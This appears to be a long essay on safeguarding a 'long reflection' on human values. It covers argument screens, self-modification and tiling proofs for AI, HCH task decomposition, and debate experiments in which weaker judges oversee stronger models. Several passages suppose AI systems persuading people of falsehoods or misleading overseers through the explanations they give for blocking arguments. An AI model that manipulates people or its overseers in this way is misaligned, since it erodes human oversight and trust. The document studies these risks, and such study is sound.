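This works only for properties that people can state with mathematical precision. Alice might prove that her value system never prefers one outcome to another that is better for everyone, but she could hardly prove that it is compassionate, or that people who adopted it would treat their neighbors well. A value system could have the agreed property and still be terrible. Bob cannot adopt values he has never seen, although the proof might persuade him to share resources with Alice's community or to let a few volunteers examine its values.

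Those volunteers would be supervised explorers. In one version, a supervisor sends several copies of a mind into a locked room to pursue a risky line of thought. They write down their conclusion, and the supervisor reads it only if all of them pass a lie-detector test while stating that they found no dangerous idea. But a sincere convert would pass the test, because they would not be lying. It would be better to compare the explorers before and after they go in. If ten different people go in and react independently, a dangerous idea will almost certainly convert at least one of them. Copies of a single mind would give weaker evidence, because they would probably all react the same way.

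From a sudden wave of conversions, the supervisor could infer that an idea is powerful, but not that it is bad, since a great moral truth might convert people just as quickly. If the supervisor keeps the converts locked in as a precaution, such a truth would not reach anyone outside.

A simpler rule is that people owe a hearing only to value systems that accept the duty to keep listening. A creed that forbade its followers to examine its rivals would then lose its claim to be heard. Outsiders could often learn whether a creed accepts this duty from a short description, or from a zero-knowledge proof offered by Alice. However, people who follow this rule refuse to hear some creeds, so a strict reading would disqualify their own view. The rule could instead be that a view qualifies for a hearing if it allows people to hear every other view that qualifies.

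The rule against creeds that forbid their followers to listen to critics may exclude one that contains a truth everyone else has missed, although an outsider who discovered that truth independently could present it without the ban. Creeds that comply with the rule but still trap their followers are a bigger problem. For example, a creed could order its followers to hear every critic but teach them that each objection proves the critic is corrupt, so they could learn nothing however long they listened.

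### Who decides what others may hear

Whoever operates a screen for dangerous arguments gains power over everyone's conclusions and could quietly block criticism of the screen. Hackenburg and colleagues see a similar danger in persuasive AI, because even if everyone had equal access to it, the companies that build it could influence public debate by deciding which positions it will argue for. Screen operators could publish a neutral description of everything they block and let independent reviewers hear appeals. Several competing screens would prevent any one operator from controlling what people think, but a dangerous argument would then need to get past only the weakest screen, and the first people it persuaded could spread it to everyone else.

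The English philosopher John Stuart Mill gave the classic argument against such control in *On Liberty* (1859). People who silence an opinion, he wrote, assume that they cannot be mistaken. The opinion may be true or contain part of the truth. Even if it is entirely false, he argued, people who never have to answer it will hold the truth as a prejudice, without understanding the reasons for it. Hearing opponents' arguments from one's own teachers is not enough, because only someone who believes them will present them at their strongest. Mill also discussed an arrangement much like supervised exploration, in which the Catholic Church let trusted clergy read heretical books to refute them but rarely gave ordinary believers permission. He objected that this made the elite better educated than the masses but no freer in their thinking.

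The conspiracy experiments give Mill some support, since people who heard a false case and then a rebuttal ended up closer to the truth than they had begun. But his argument only works if people seriously consider the rebuttal, and someone in a trap never will. Mill accepted a similar exception elsewhere in the book. He denied that people should be free to sell themselves into slavery, because the sale would destroy the freedom that justified letting them choose. By the same reasoning, he might have accepted a screen that blocked only traps. The screen in the example is much harder to justify, because it blocks a fifth of good arguments to protect people from something nobody has yet observed. Until there is evidence that traps exist, speed limits and rules about honesty seem better.

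Dai thinks people could be manipulated even if nobody meant to manipulate them. Machine-learning systems often fail on inputs unlike those they were trained on, and Dai expects human values to fail in the same way. On this view, humans resemble badly designed AIs, full of security holes, that have been safe only under a narrow range of conditions. An AI trying to help might give people so much power so quickly that their moral development could not keep up. It might search for what they like most and discover experiences that override their judgment. It might also respond to a request for moral advice with a mistaken but almost irresistible argument.

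Ordinary training could produce an AI that persuades people whether or not it is right. If developers asked professional philosophers to grade its moral arguments, for example, it would learn to convince philosophers. In 2025 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues used a second model to choose the replies most likely to persuade. This made openly available models 2.3 points more persuasive and reduced the share of their claims that were accurate by 2.2 percentage points. One proposed remedy is to train the AI on questions with known answers and penalize it whenever it convinces a judge of something false. But the person who suggested this doubts it would work, and an AI that learned to be honest about arithmetic might still mislead people about ethics.

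A more optimistic reply is that an aligned AI would probably be an obedient assistant with no philosophical views of its own to promote, so people could wait and use it to help solve these problems. This would remove one motive for manipulation, but Dai's examples do not require a motive. An assistant could mislead its owner just by answering a question as convincingly as it can. An AI that screens arguments could mislead its overseers in the same way, because its explanation for blocking an argument is itself an unscreened attempt to persuade them.

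## Limiting self-modification and cognitive enhancement

Screens and speed limits control which arguments reach a person, but not changes to the mind that person uses to judge them. During a long reflection, many people will want such changes, whether to remember more, follow longer arguments or feel less anger, and people who run as software could edit themselves directly. Many of these changes might be improvements, but a person who evaluates a change afterwards will do so with a mind it has already altered.

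### Why changing a mind differs from informing it

New facts usually don't change a person's standards. Suppose Alfred takes his puppy to the park every day to make it happy, then learns that it is a simple robot that feels nothing. He stops going, but he still cares about puppies being happy, and by that standard the trips were a waste of time.

Carlsmith asks you to imagine that you are an altruist and know that reading a certain novel would turn you into an egoist. You could be certain of this and still not know whether to read it, because you can know what you would believe afterwards without knowing whether you would be right.

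He also describes a machine that produces bliss. Its users come to see time in it as the highest good, because it gives their brains very strong reward signals of the same kind as those from travel, good food or falling in love. Nobody lies to them, and they may be free to leave whenever they like. Suppose you now care more about your friends and your work than about pleasure, and know that the machine would reverse this. You could call the result an addiction, or you could think that you had underrated pleasure because you had never felt much of it.

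In *Deconstructing Superintelligence*, Perrier (2026) states the general problem in algebra. Let U be an update to a system and D the system's way of telling things apart, which it uses to assess itself. If UD = DU, the system gets the same result whether it assesses itself before or after the update. If the update alters D, the two orders can give different results, and any self-description built from D will usually change too, unless the differences cancel. Perrier infers that something must stay outside the update's reach, or nobody can tell what the update has preserved. For ordinary software, engineers meet this need by keeping external records of earlier versions. The algebra can't show which assessment is better, but it suggests that a safeguard should hold something fixed.

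The problem gets worse as the changes grow. Carlsmith imagines a version of himself, with a brain the size of a galaxy, that wants to fill the world with patterns of light bouncing between tiny mirrors. It can't explain the appeal to him and admits that the patterns are probably not conscious, but it warns him that creating a world of happy puppies instead would be a terrible mistake. He can't tell whether it has discovered something precious or turned into an alien. He finds it much easier to trust an imagined "ghost" of himself that can go anywhere, watch anyone's life and think for as long as it likes, but is not much smarter than he is and cannot alter itself.

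One reader replied to Carlsmith with an idea from the novelist R. Scott Bakker. Like Dai, Bakker expects human judgment to fail outside the conditions that shaped it. The more people alter their own brains, the further they go into what he calls "crash space", where their mental tools still seem to fit the problem but no longer work. He thinks even the ability to wipe painful memories could be disastrous if everyone had it. The reader would trust a wiser version of themselves, but only within the human range. Bakker's evidence includes psychotic episodes, in which people lose their grip on reality without noticing. These episodes show how badly a damaged brain can judge, but they are weaker evidence about a carefully improved one. Better evidence isn't available because nobody has yet left the human range.

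### Five limits applied to one enhancement

Suppose Maya is part of a long reflection. Like most people, she can hold only about four things in mind at once. An implant would let her hold forty, so she could compare whole moral theories without losing track. But suppose it would also have an unexpected side effect, making general principles so vivid to her that individual people would start to matter less to her.

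Doctors could limit the pace of enhancement by raising Maya's capacity by only an item or two each year, which would give her friends time to notice a change. Christiano favors this sort of caution. He writes that the moral change people know best and trust most comes from talking, making small adjustments to their own nature, and raising new generations. But small changes can still add up unnoticed. If each step reduces Maya's concern for individuals by 2 percent, and nobody notices a drop of less than 5 percent in a single step, twenty steps will remove a third of it (0.98^20 ≈ 0.67) without anyone noticing. Asking for her consent at each step would not help much, because the earlier steps would already have changed her. Comparing her with interviews recorded before the first step would be more likely to reveal the loss.

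Maya could also make only one change at a time. If she gets the implant in the same month as a drug that calms her anger, her new coolness toward individuals could come from either. Spacing them out makes the cause easier to find, but changes that are harmless alone may be harmful together. Twenty possible changes form 190 pairs, and Maya learns nothing about the pairs by testing each change alone. Even the implant by itself may amount to more than one change. Carlsmith points out that human beliefs, desires and habits of thought are tangled together, with no separate part for values that an engineer could leave untouched while improving everything else.

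A third rule would allow only reversible changes. Maya can switch the implant off, but she has to want to, and she will still remember the conclusions she reached with it. The implant would be safer if it switched itself off for one month every year, so that she had to review her conclusions without it. During that month, she might be unable to follow her own arguments. She could write them out in small steps and check each one, as mathematicians do with long proofs, but this would be harder if a conclusion depended on weighing forty considerations at once. If Maya were a digital mind, an operator could instead restore an earlier copy of her, but she would lose what she had learned since that copy was made.

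The organizers could also create a comparison group by randomly choosing half of the volunteers to wait ten years for the implant. Comparing volunteers with everyone else would be less reliable, because people who are eager for an implant may already differ from the rest. If both groups come to care less about individuals, the likely cause is the arguments they have all been hearing, but if only the implant users do, the cause is probably the implant. With digital minds the comparison could be more exact, because an edited and an unedited copy of Maya could hear the same arguments. Either comparison could show whether the implant changes people's values, but the organizers would still have to decide whether any change was for the worse. The comparison group might also not last, because few people will agree to wait if implant users win most of the debates and get the best jobs.

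The last limit is to improve judgment before changing desires. Maya would get the implant before any treatment to make her more generous or less jealous, so that she could judge more clearly whether to accept it. This order makes sense when judgment and desire are separate enough to change one without the other. Someone who deletes their jealousy before understanding what it does for them may later regret it or lose the ability to regret it. But improving Maya's memory has had the side effect of changing what she cares about, which breaks the rule without anyone noticing.

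Some philosophers would reverse this order. Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu argued in 2008 that making people smarter without making them morally better is dangerous, because it would help a small malicious minority do enormous harm. They called for research into moral enhancement, meaning biological ways to strengthen traits such as altruism and a sense of justice. John Harris replied that education and better reasoning are the right means of moral improvement. He thought people who could not choose wrongly would lose a freedom that virtue requires. He also thought that traits that lead to wickedness are often needed for goodness. For example, a drug that removed aggression might also remove anger at injustice.

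Persson and Savulescu have a point about reflection, since a more intelligent malicious participant would be better at manipulating the others. But how much people should sacrifice for strangers is one of the questions the reflection is supposed to answer. If the organizers give everyone a drug that increases altruism, they partly answer that question in advance, and an egoist could fairly complain that the drug biases participants against egoism. The complaint has less force against a treatment for uncontrollable rage, because such rage makes it hard to think about any moral view.

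### The case against too much caution

Before he published *The Precipice*, Ord co-wrote the best-known argument against this kind of caution. In *The Reversal Test*, Bostrom and Ord (2006) suspect that much opposition to enhancement comes from status quo bias, an irrational preference for how things already are. They cite a survey of California electricity customers, who could choose among six combinations of price and reliability. Of those with reliable service, 60 percent preferred to keep what they had, and only 6 percent chose the cheaper, less reliable service that other customers had. Of those with the less reliable service, 58 percent preferred to keep it, and only 6 percent chose the reliable one.

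The reversal test is meant to expose such a bias. Suppose a critic says that raising Maya's capacity above four items would do more harm than good. The test is to ask the critic whether lowering it to three would be better. Almost anyone would say no. The critic must therefore believe that four is a local optimum, where a small change in either direction makes things worse. Few points on a long scale are like that, so it would be a remarkable coincidence if humans were at one. Unless the critic has a good explanation for why they are, there is reason to suspect status quo bias.

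Bostrom and Ord consider four possible explanations:

- Evolution may have found the best level. They reply that evolution selected for reproduction in an ancient environment, where a bigger brain needed scarce food and a baby's head had to fit through the birth canal. Neither limit matters as much now, and reproductive success was never the same thing as a good life.
- The transition may be too costly. Schools would have to rewrite their lessons, for example, but they would pay this cost once, while the benefits would be permanent.
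- The change may be too risky. That is a reason to refuse only if the expected losses exceed the expected gains. Greater intelligence could also help people to deal with other dangers, such as pandemics.
- A radically enhanced Maya may be a different person, which could be bad for the original one. Bostrom and Ord compare her to a child, whose mind also changes profoundly, although nobody thinks it bad for children to grow up.

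They also offer a double reversal test, which takes account of all four explanations at once. In it, a poison in the water supply is about to cause everyone mild brain damage. Scientists have a safe gene therapy that permanently raises intelligence by just enough to cancel the damage, and it seems clear that people should take it. Years later the poison starts to disappear, so everyone will become smarter than they were at the start. It would be absurd to put more poison in the water to prevent this. But once the poison is gone, the outcome is the same as if people had taken the therapy without ever being poisoned, so if it is good in the first case, it should also be good in the second.

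Bostrom and Ord then imagine a series of such poisonings, each followed by therapy and recovery, until people are far more intelligent than anyone today. They ask when someone should have refused. This is a good challenge to Bakker, because no single step obviously takes people out of the human range. But Maya lost a third of her concern for individuals through steps that each seemed harmless, so a series with no obviously bad step can still end badly.

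Bostrom and Ord accept that the test is less conclusive for very large changes, such as a rise from four items to forty, because a wide range is more likely than a narrow one to contain an optimum. The philosopher Steve Clarke (2016) argues that the test is useful in fewer situations than they thought, and that they missed one way to meet its burden of proof. Applying the test to reflection is also difficult because someone has to judge whether each outcome would be good, and the implant may change how people make that judgment.

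The test is still useful against arbitrary limits, including limits on pace. If the organizers allow Maya one step a year and think a faster or slower pace would be worse, they should be able to explain why. A good explanation would be that each step takes about a year to check.

A deeper objection to caution is that unenhanced humans may be unable to solve the problems at all. Bostrom and Ord imagine a tribe of *Australopithecus*, early relatives of humans with much smaller brains, debating whether to raise their intelligence to the modern level. They could not have foreseen science, literature or humor. Even if they had reflected for a million years first, they would probably never have thought of most of the questions in modern ethics. Humans may be in the same position. Dai thinks it quite likely that some problems about the nature of morality have answers that people have not been smart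 enough to find. If so, strict limits on enhancement could keep the reflection safe but prevent it from succeeding.

Modern humans think the australopithecines would have been right to enhance themselves, but modern humans are the product of that change, just as convinced egoists are the product of the novel. An australopithecine who cared only about its own troop might not have found the change appealing. The objection is stronger for mistakes that a less intelligent mind can recognize once someone points them out. If Maya uses her implant to find a contradiction in a moral theory, people without implants can check her work. They would have good reason to allow that use even if they did not yet trust her judgment about what is worth valuing.

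### Proving that an agent will keep its goals

A digital mind might modify itself a billion times. To have a 90 percent chance of avoiding every harmful change, it would have to keep the risk from each modification to about one in ten billion, if the risks are independent. Ordinary judgment is far less reliable than that. This is one argument for using mathematical proof to check modifications, an approach researchers have studied mostly for AI.

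Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) describe the problem of "tiling" in *Understanding Trust*. A set of properties tiles if an agent with those properties has no motive to change them, so that they repeat from one version of the agent to the next like tiles on a floor. A proof of this for a well-designed AI would show that, under the proof's assumptions, the AI would not choose to remove its own safeguards, but it would not show that the safeguards were good.

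The proof has to work without predicting what the later versions will do. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *New report* (2015) explains that an agent able to predict a smarter successor's actions in detail would already be as smart as the successor. The agent must therefore find general reasons to trust its successor, just as you can expect a chess champion to beat you without knowing which moves the champion will make.

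Early work ran into the Löbian obstacle, named after the logician Martin Löb. Suppose an AI acts only when it can prove that an action is safe, and it wants to build a smarter successor that follows the same rule and uses the same system of logic. It must first establish that whatever the successor proves safe really is safe, which requires it to trust every proof in its own system. Löb showed that if a system can prove "if X is provable in this system, then X is true", it can already prove X. If a system could prove that everything it proves is true, that would include the case where X is "0 equals 1", and the system could then prove that 0 equals 1. A consistent system therefore cannot prove that all its own proofs are sound. *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) points out that the AI cannot even affirm that its reasoning was sound before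 the modification. It could approve a successor with a weaker system of logic, but the next successor would have to be weaker still.

One way around the obstacle is to require high probability instead of certainty. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) requires only approximate trust in a successor over a limited period. Demski and colleagues study agents that choose whatever they expect to work out best, and they credit Stuart Armstrong with noticing that Löb's theorem does not apply to reasoning with probabilities. In their simplest proof, an agent chooses in advance a complete plan for every situation. For any plan that includes self-modification, another plan produces the same outward behavior without it. If results depend only on behavior, the agent has no reason to prefer the plan that includes self-modification.

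The proof covers an agent that has already decided everything, so the agent never has to trust a later self. Demski and colleagues also prove a version for agents that decide as they go. This version assumes that the agent's separate decisions already fit together well, which they call "a bold and unjustifiable assumption", and they look for weaker ones. *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax* allows the agent to be somewhat wrong about its own future choices. The guarantee weakens by the size of the error, so it becomes exact only if the error shrinks to zero as the agent learns.

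The 2025 proofs also assume that self-modifications always work as intended. Demski reports in *Understanding Trust Project Update* (2026) that a follow-up paper drops this assumption and gives every action some chance of disrupting the agent's thinking. The theorems are still far from practical use. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (2026) treats it as an open question whether current AI systems would keep their goals through a long series of updates. It adds that earlier guarantees must be rechecked when a system revises how it improves itself.

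Even a perfect proof would not show that an agent reflects well. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) concludes that the option to self-modify is harmless only if the agent foresees the effects of each change and judges them by its current utility function, the formula it uses to rank outcomes. Such an agent would refuse the bliss machine if it ranked friendship above pleasure, but it would also refuse any moral discovery that conflicted with its current ranking. If slave owners in 1800 could have guaranteed that their descendants would keep their values, they would have prevented moral progress as well as value drift.

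Humans also lack a fixed ranking to preserve. *Embedded Agency* (2019) notes that an agent may not fully understand its own goals. Its successor must act in situations the original agent could not have understood, and must respect goals that the successor can see are inconsistent. In *Seeking Collaborators*, Demski expects near-term results to apply mainly to AIs whose values are fully specified. He hopes eventually to cover AIs that serve people who are still uncertain what they value.

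A proof could be more useful for an AI with a narrower job. Maya's organizers might want such an AI to make sure that her implant switches off every year and that nobody pressures the comparison group into giving up. The AI would not have to determine what Maya ought to value, only to keep enforcing those rules as it became more capable. But it would enforce a badly chosen rule just as reliably, so people would still need a way to change the rules.

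## Keeping each episode of deliberation short

Even people who refuse every implant will change over a long reflection. After a century of study, friendship and argument, a philosopher may hold values she would have hated at the start. One proposed safeguard is to keep each episode of deliberation short. A person works on a question for an hour or a day, hands over a written result and stops. Someone fresh then does the next piece of work, perhaps a digital copy of the same person as they were that morning. This gives each person little time to grow bitter, lose interest in other people or come under a colleague's influence. But few hard moral questions can be answered that quickly, so somebody has to divide them into pieces that fit within one episode.

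### Hugh and his copies

Christiano's *Humans Consulting HCH* (2018) describes an extreme version, in which a person named Hugh has a machine that answers any question exactly as he would if he had the machine. In effect, Hugh can consult a copy of himself, who can consult another copy, and so on indefinitely. The arrangement is called HCH, which stands recursively for "Humans Consulting HCH".

Suppose Hugh has one hour to decide where in the country to buy a house. He asks ten copies of himself to each find the best place in a different region. Each of them asks ten more copies about particular cities, and further down, a copy spends an hour finding out how safe one neighborhood is. Each copy compares the ten answers it receives and passes a single recommendation back up. Hugh then chooses from a list of ten places, although he has never visited any of them.

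Hugh could handle a moral question the same way. If someone asks him how much people should sacrifice for those who will live in a million years, he might ask one copy for the best argument that distance in time matters and another for the best objection. A third could work out what his own view implies about a simpler case, such as burying poison that will leak in two centuries.

With ten subquestions for every question and five levels below the first, the arrangement needs 1 + 10 + 100 + 1,000 + 10,000 + 100,000 = 111,111 sessions. At an hour each, that is about 12.7 years of continuous thought. If the copies can work at the same time, the answer could arrive after about six hours. Two more levels would bring the total to almost 1,270 years, and still no copy would have thought for more than an hour. But if each of the ten answers takes four minutes to read, Hugh has only 20 minutes of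 the hour left to choose his questions and think about the replies.

A commenter on Christiano's essay objected that the definition may have many solutions, some of them weird. For example, if every copy repeats whatever the next copy says, and the chain never ends, any answer would fit the definition. Fixing the number of levels removes this problem, because the copies at the bottom have to answer without help.

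In *A formalization of indirect normativity*, Christiano (2012) had earlier proposed something closer to one person thinking for centuries. He tried to define a goal for an AI precisely without listing what is valuable. "Indirect normativity" is Bostrom's name for giving an AI a way to find out what to value. In Christiano's version, a particular person lives in a simulated environment with an extremely powerful computer and eventually produces a number, which an AI outside the simulation tries to make as large as possible. The simulated person can take as long as they need and seek out any experience they think would improve their judgment.

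That freedom is attractive, but such an environment might twist people badly and unpredictably. Vladimir Slepnev also pointed out that the person might realize they are probably in a simulation and start to behave differently. Christiano claimed only that the proposal was, to his knowledge, the first precise goal that would not obviously lead to terrible results. He did not think it adequately solved the problem of controlling AI. HCH avoids one of the proposal's dangers because no single mind has to live through the whole process.

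### How one bad session spreads

Suppose that each session has a 0.1 percent chance of being corrupt, perhaps because an odd sentence in the notes misleads Hugh, and that a corrupt answer spoils every answer above it. Among 111,111 sessions, about 111 will go wrong. The chance that none does is 0.999^111,111, or less than 10^-48, so failure is practically certain. The real risk is lower because Hugh would notice some of the bad answers and throw them out. But he would have to catch nearly all of them, because if one in a hundred slipped through, the chance of failure would still be about two-thirds.

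Voting helps much more. If three copies work independently at each point and the answer given by at least two of them is kept, the vote fails only when at least two copies go wrong, which has a probability of about 3 × 0.001², or three in a million. The risk of failure over the whole tree falls to about 28 percent with three copies at each point and about 0.1 percent with five. Three copies raise the total thinking time to 38 years, and five raise it to 63.

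These figures assume the copies fail independently, but copies of one mind are especially prone to correlated failure. Suppose just one corruption in a hundred has a cause that affects every copy at that point. The risk with three voters then rises from 28 to about 76 percent, and adding voters can't bring it below 67 percent. For example, if Hugh underrates the suffering of animals, all his copies will too, and they will vote unanimously.

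Replacing some copies with different people would make shared errors less likely, but people from the same culture may still share many prejudices, and the same flaw could affect several entire courses of reflection. Voting on moral questions is also harder than it looks from the arithmetic. Three essays about future generations will never match word for word, so another session has to decide whether they agree, and that session can also make mistakes.

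### Can hard questions be divided?

The research organization Ought (2020) tested the idea with film reviews by Roger Ebert. An expert read a whole review, made a claim about it that was almost certainly true or almost certainly false, and supported the claim with a small tree of subclaims and quotations. A second expert added quotations that undermined the argument. Each judge saw only one step of the argument and decided, for example, whether certain quotations supported a subclaim. If the judges found any step weak, the whole argument failed.

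Judges who saw a claim without any argument did no better than chance. With the full trees, the method classified 69 percent of 49 claims correctly. Only one of the 11 claims it accepted was false, but it also rejected 14 of the 24 true ones. Ought chose the cutoffs for this result after seeing the data. Two other settings gave accuracies of only 59 and 55 percent, compared with 51 percent for calling every claim false.

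Many of the mistakes came from lost context. One false claim was that a film featured a group of high-school activists. The supporting quotations called the activists "kids" and "brats", by which the reviewer meant immature adults. This was clear from the whole review, but the evidence was scattered, so no short quotation could correct the impression. In another experiment, people took ten-minute turns at mathematics problems and left notes for the next person. The groups struggled, though the organizer could not tell whether the problems, the teams or the software were to blame.

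Dividing the work has worked far better on a mechanical task. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, used the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves a stack of disks between three pegs, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 1,048,575 moves. The team gave each move to a fresh session of GPT-4.1 mini, a small language model, which saw only the strategy, the current position and the previous move. The system collected answers for each move until one answer led by three votes, and it completed the puzzle without an error.

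A probability calculation shows why so few votes were enough. If each answer is right with probability p and there is only one possible wrong answer, the chance that the right answer is the first to lead by k votes is 1/(1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k). For p = 0.999 and k = 3, the wrong answer wins about once in a billion contests, so the chance of any error in a million moves is about 0.1 percent. The required lead grows only logarithmically with the number of moves.

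Here too, mistakes were not fully independent. Meyerson and colleagues found that the first two votes on a move were both wrong more often than expected by chance, especially when they accepted very long or badly formatted answers. Discarding those answers made double errors rarer, but one move still took 18 rounds of voting. A similar rule for Hugh might be to discard the work of any session in which he wrote far more than usual or became unusually excited, although a real moral discovery might also cause either.

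The puzzle was an easy case because the researchers had supplied the strategy, and each session only had to carry it out. Nobody has given Hugh a strategy for ethics, so his copies must decide how to divide each question, and *Recursive Language Models* (2025) reports that this choice can greatly affect how well AI systems perform. Suppose Hugh wants to know whether it is wrong to create a mind that will suffer a little but mostly enjoy its life. If he asks one copy how much the mind will enjoy its life and another how much it will suffer, he has already assumed that nothing else matters. Even if both copies answered perfectly, a vote between them would not reveal what he had left out.

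### Checking one branch instead of the whole tree

Debate lets a judge use a large tree of questions without checking all of it. Two AIs defend opposite answers before the judge. Whenever one divides the question, the other picks the part it considers weakest, and they argue only about that part. With Hugh's tree, the judge might follow a single path through six levels instead of checking 111,111 sessions. The theory in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) requires that a human can easily verify each division, and a debater who proposes one that fails the check loses at once. Under this rule, the judge could reject Hugh's division into pleasure and suffering, but only if they noticed the assumption behind it.

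Experiments with simpler debates have given mixed results. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), 507 people judged claims on unfamiliar scientific and technological topics, such as the history of supersonic aircraft. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued opposite sides in three turns of at most 100 words each. Reading a debate raised people's accuracy from 41 to 58 percent, while talking with a single AI that argued for one answer did not help. Groups of judges did best with weighted voting, which raised their accuracy from 46 to 65 percent.

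AI judges mostly did not benefit from debate. In one comparison, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 85 to 90 percent but lowered Claude Sonnet 4's from 85 to 79. Carro and colleagues also studied panels whose members discussed the case. When the members were similar, outnumbered judges gave up right answers more often than they corrected wrong ones. In diverse panels, the opposite happened. Hugh's copies are as similar as judges can be, so they should probably vote without discussing the case first.

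*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) studied weaker AIs that judged stronger ones on programming and logic problems. One AI proposed a solution and another criticized it. Adding the critic clearly improved the judge's verdicts in three of five pairings and made no difference in the other two. It helped when the critic was better than the judge at spotting wrong answers and the judge checked the critic's claims. In the other two pairings, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge did less checking of its own once it had a critic to summarize. Further rounds of rebuttal added no measurable improvement, so Hugh might get most of the benefit by having one capable critic read each answer.

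All these experiments used questions with known answers, which let the researchers count mistakes. *On the Reliability of Networks of AI Agents* (2026) develops a mathematical theory of how errors spread between AIs. The theory covers the Towers of Hanoi system but leaves out general debate because the messages are "soft, persuasive, and sometimes confidently wrong". Moral arguments are often like that too. Human assemblies that meet for a few days discuss questions more like Hugh's, but their members remember each session and influence one another throughout.

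### What nobody can learn in an hour

Dai thinks that dividing questions this way loses much of what people know. *Can corrigibility be learned safely?* (2018) compares it to translation. A good translator knows far more about a language than they could write down, but can use that knowledge only when they see a whole sentence in context. If each copy of the translator gets a single word, every copy still has the knowledge but none can use it. Christiano wanted to use the method to train AI that would stay helpful and leave its users in control. Dai suspects that understanding what another person wants, and balancing it against their values, also depends on this kind of knowledge.

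Moral insight may take even longer to acquire. Someone who has nursed a dying parent for a year may come to understand dignity in a way that no hour-long session or memo could teach. A reader of the mathematics experiment was reminded of Scott Alexander's story about alchemists, who must spend years learning what their predecessors knew before they can add anything. In the story, editors rewrite old knowledge so that newcomers can absorb it faster. Hugh's copies could do the same for arguments, but probably not for what someone learns by caring for a dying parent.

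In another exchange with Christiano, Dai complained that such a system imitates what people do in the short term and discards the inner changes that may matter most in the long term. A time limit stops moral growth along with drift. Longer sessions would allow more growth, but Dai points out that larger chunks of work are also more likely to corrupt the person, while smaller ones lose more knowledge. Nobody knows whether any length avoids both problems. For example, a month might be long enough for Hugh to understand an unfamiliar way of life, but also for a charismatic teacher to convert him.

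Christiano accepts that some abilities will be lost. He would divide the work anyway and rely on a modest core of skill that grows as more copies work together. The copies would not need to understand people well at first, as long as they could improve and did not work against their user. They could also learn from books and outside experts. Dai replies that this only moves the problem to the experts, because an AI may corrupt them by asking large questions but will not learn enough by asking only small ones.

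### Dangerous messages and drifting records

Short sessions protect people from slow corruption, but not from an idea that can corrupt them as soon as they read it. If a copy near the bottom of the tree falls for such an idea, its answer may pass the idea to the copy above, who has never seen it and has no defenses against it. *Recursive Models for Long-Horizon Reasoning* (2026) describes a partial protection in AI systems that divide tasks. When a subtask ends, the system discards the reasoning and keeps only the result, so mistakes in the reasoning cannot mislead the rest of the system unless they affect the result. Hugh's copies could likewise destroy their rough notes, but a corrupting idea could still spread because the most persuasive sentence a copy writes during its hour is likely to end up in its answer.

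Christiano has therefore considered limiting what Hugh may read. In one version, Hugh would respond only to the billion most common queries. This would almost certainly exclude any argument carefully designed to exploit a weakness in him, but it would also exclude most new moral ideas. Dai expects an overseer with such restricted input to become too literal and to miss ambiguities without realizing it. A milder limit would let some copies answer only yes or no, which is enough to report whether a neighborhood is safe but not to argue for a moral view.

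Drift can also build up in the written record, even if the person never changes. Suppose an operator restores Hugh to the same state every morning. He reads yesterday's summary of the reflection, thinks for a day and writes a new one. In the first summary, he writes that insects probably feel pain, but that he is far from sure. In a later one he cuts "far from sure" to save space, and in another he cuts "probably". If each summary preserves 99 percent of the doubt in the previous one, less than 3 percent will remain after a year (0.99^365 ≈ 0.026). A psychologist who examined Hugh would not detect this drift, because he starts every morning in the same state.

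Christiano made a related point in his replies to Dai: "A giant organization made of aligned agents can be unaligned." Each of Hugh's sessions may be honest and sensible while their combined work leads to a result he would never have chosen. Testing his character would not reveal this, so someone would have to inspect the record.

The organizers could keep every summary and ask a separate copy to compare the newest with the first. That copy should not see the versions in between, which might gradually accustom him to the change. Some doubts ought to disappear because Hugh has resolved them, so he could attach a reason whenever he removed a qualification, and other copies could check a random sample of those reasons. If a tenth of the reasons were bad, a sample of 50 would almost certainly include at least one bad one (1 − 0.9^50 ≈ 0.995). But a sample that size would probably miss a single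 decisive mistake among thousands. Checking every reason would be safer, but after ten years of daily summaries, that would itself take many sessions.

Dai also doubts that anyone could gather enough evidence to trust such a system with philosophical questions. Nobody knows what a group of people would conclude after thinking for a very long time in ideal conditions, so nobody can check the system's answers against those conclusions. Christiano answered that he would happily let his future self use a toaster or a textbook without a philosophical theory of how either affects his reasoning. Dai attributes that confidence to long experience, since people have read textbooks for centuries and usually recover from the mistakes in them. Nobody has such experience with 111,111 copies of Hugh, and a smarter rival might find and exploit errors that no human would notice.

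Christiano's aim is more modest than Dai's standard. The AI he hopes to build has to be competent and help people stay in control while they reflect however they prefer, but it does not have to reach the conclusions they would reach after ideal reflection. He grants that even if it works, an important question will remain unsolved: "Can we avoid value drift over the process of deliberation?"

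## What structured human deliberation shows about drift and polarization

Nobody has observed a reflection that lasted for centuries, but social scientists have often measured how people's views change over an hour or a weekend of discussing politics. These experiments are the closest thing to direct evidence on whether deliberation itself makes values drift. Participants mostly discussed issues such as taxes and refugees, which are very different from questions such as what should happen to other galaxies. Still, some of the same forces would probably affect any group that deliberated for long enough.

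### How like-minded groups become more extreme

When people who already lean the same way discuss an issue, they usually end up leaning further that way, which psychologists call group polarization. *What Happened on Deliberation Day?* (Schkade, Sunstein and Hastie, 2007) describes an experiment with 63 Colorado citizens, who met in groups of about six. Some groups came from mostly liberal Boulder and the others from mostly conservative Colorado Springs. They discussed climate change, affirmative action and civil unions for same-sex couples, and each person gave their opinions privately before and after. The liberals became more liberal on all three issues and the conservatives became more conservative, so the two cities ended up further apart. Members of each group also came to agree with one another more, so the meetings may well have looked successful to the people in them.

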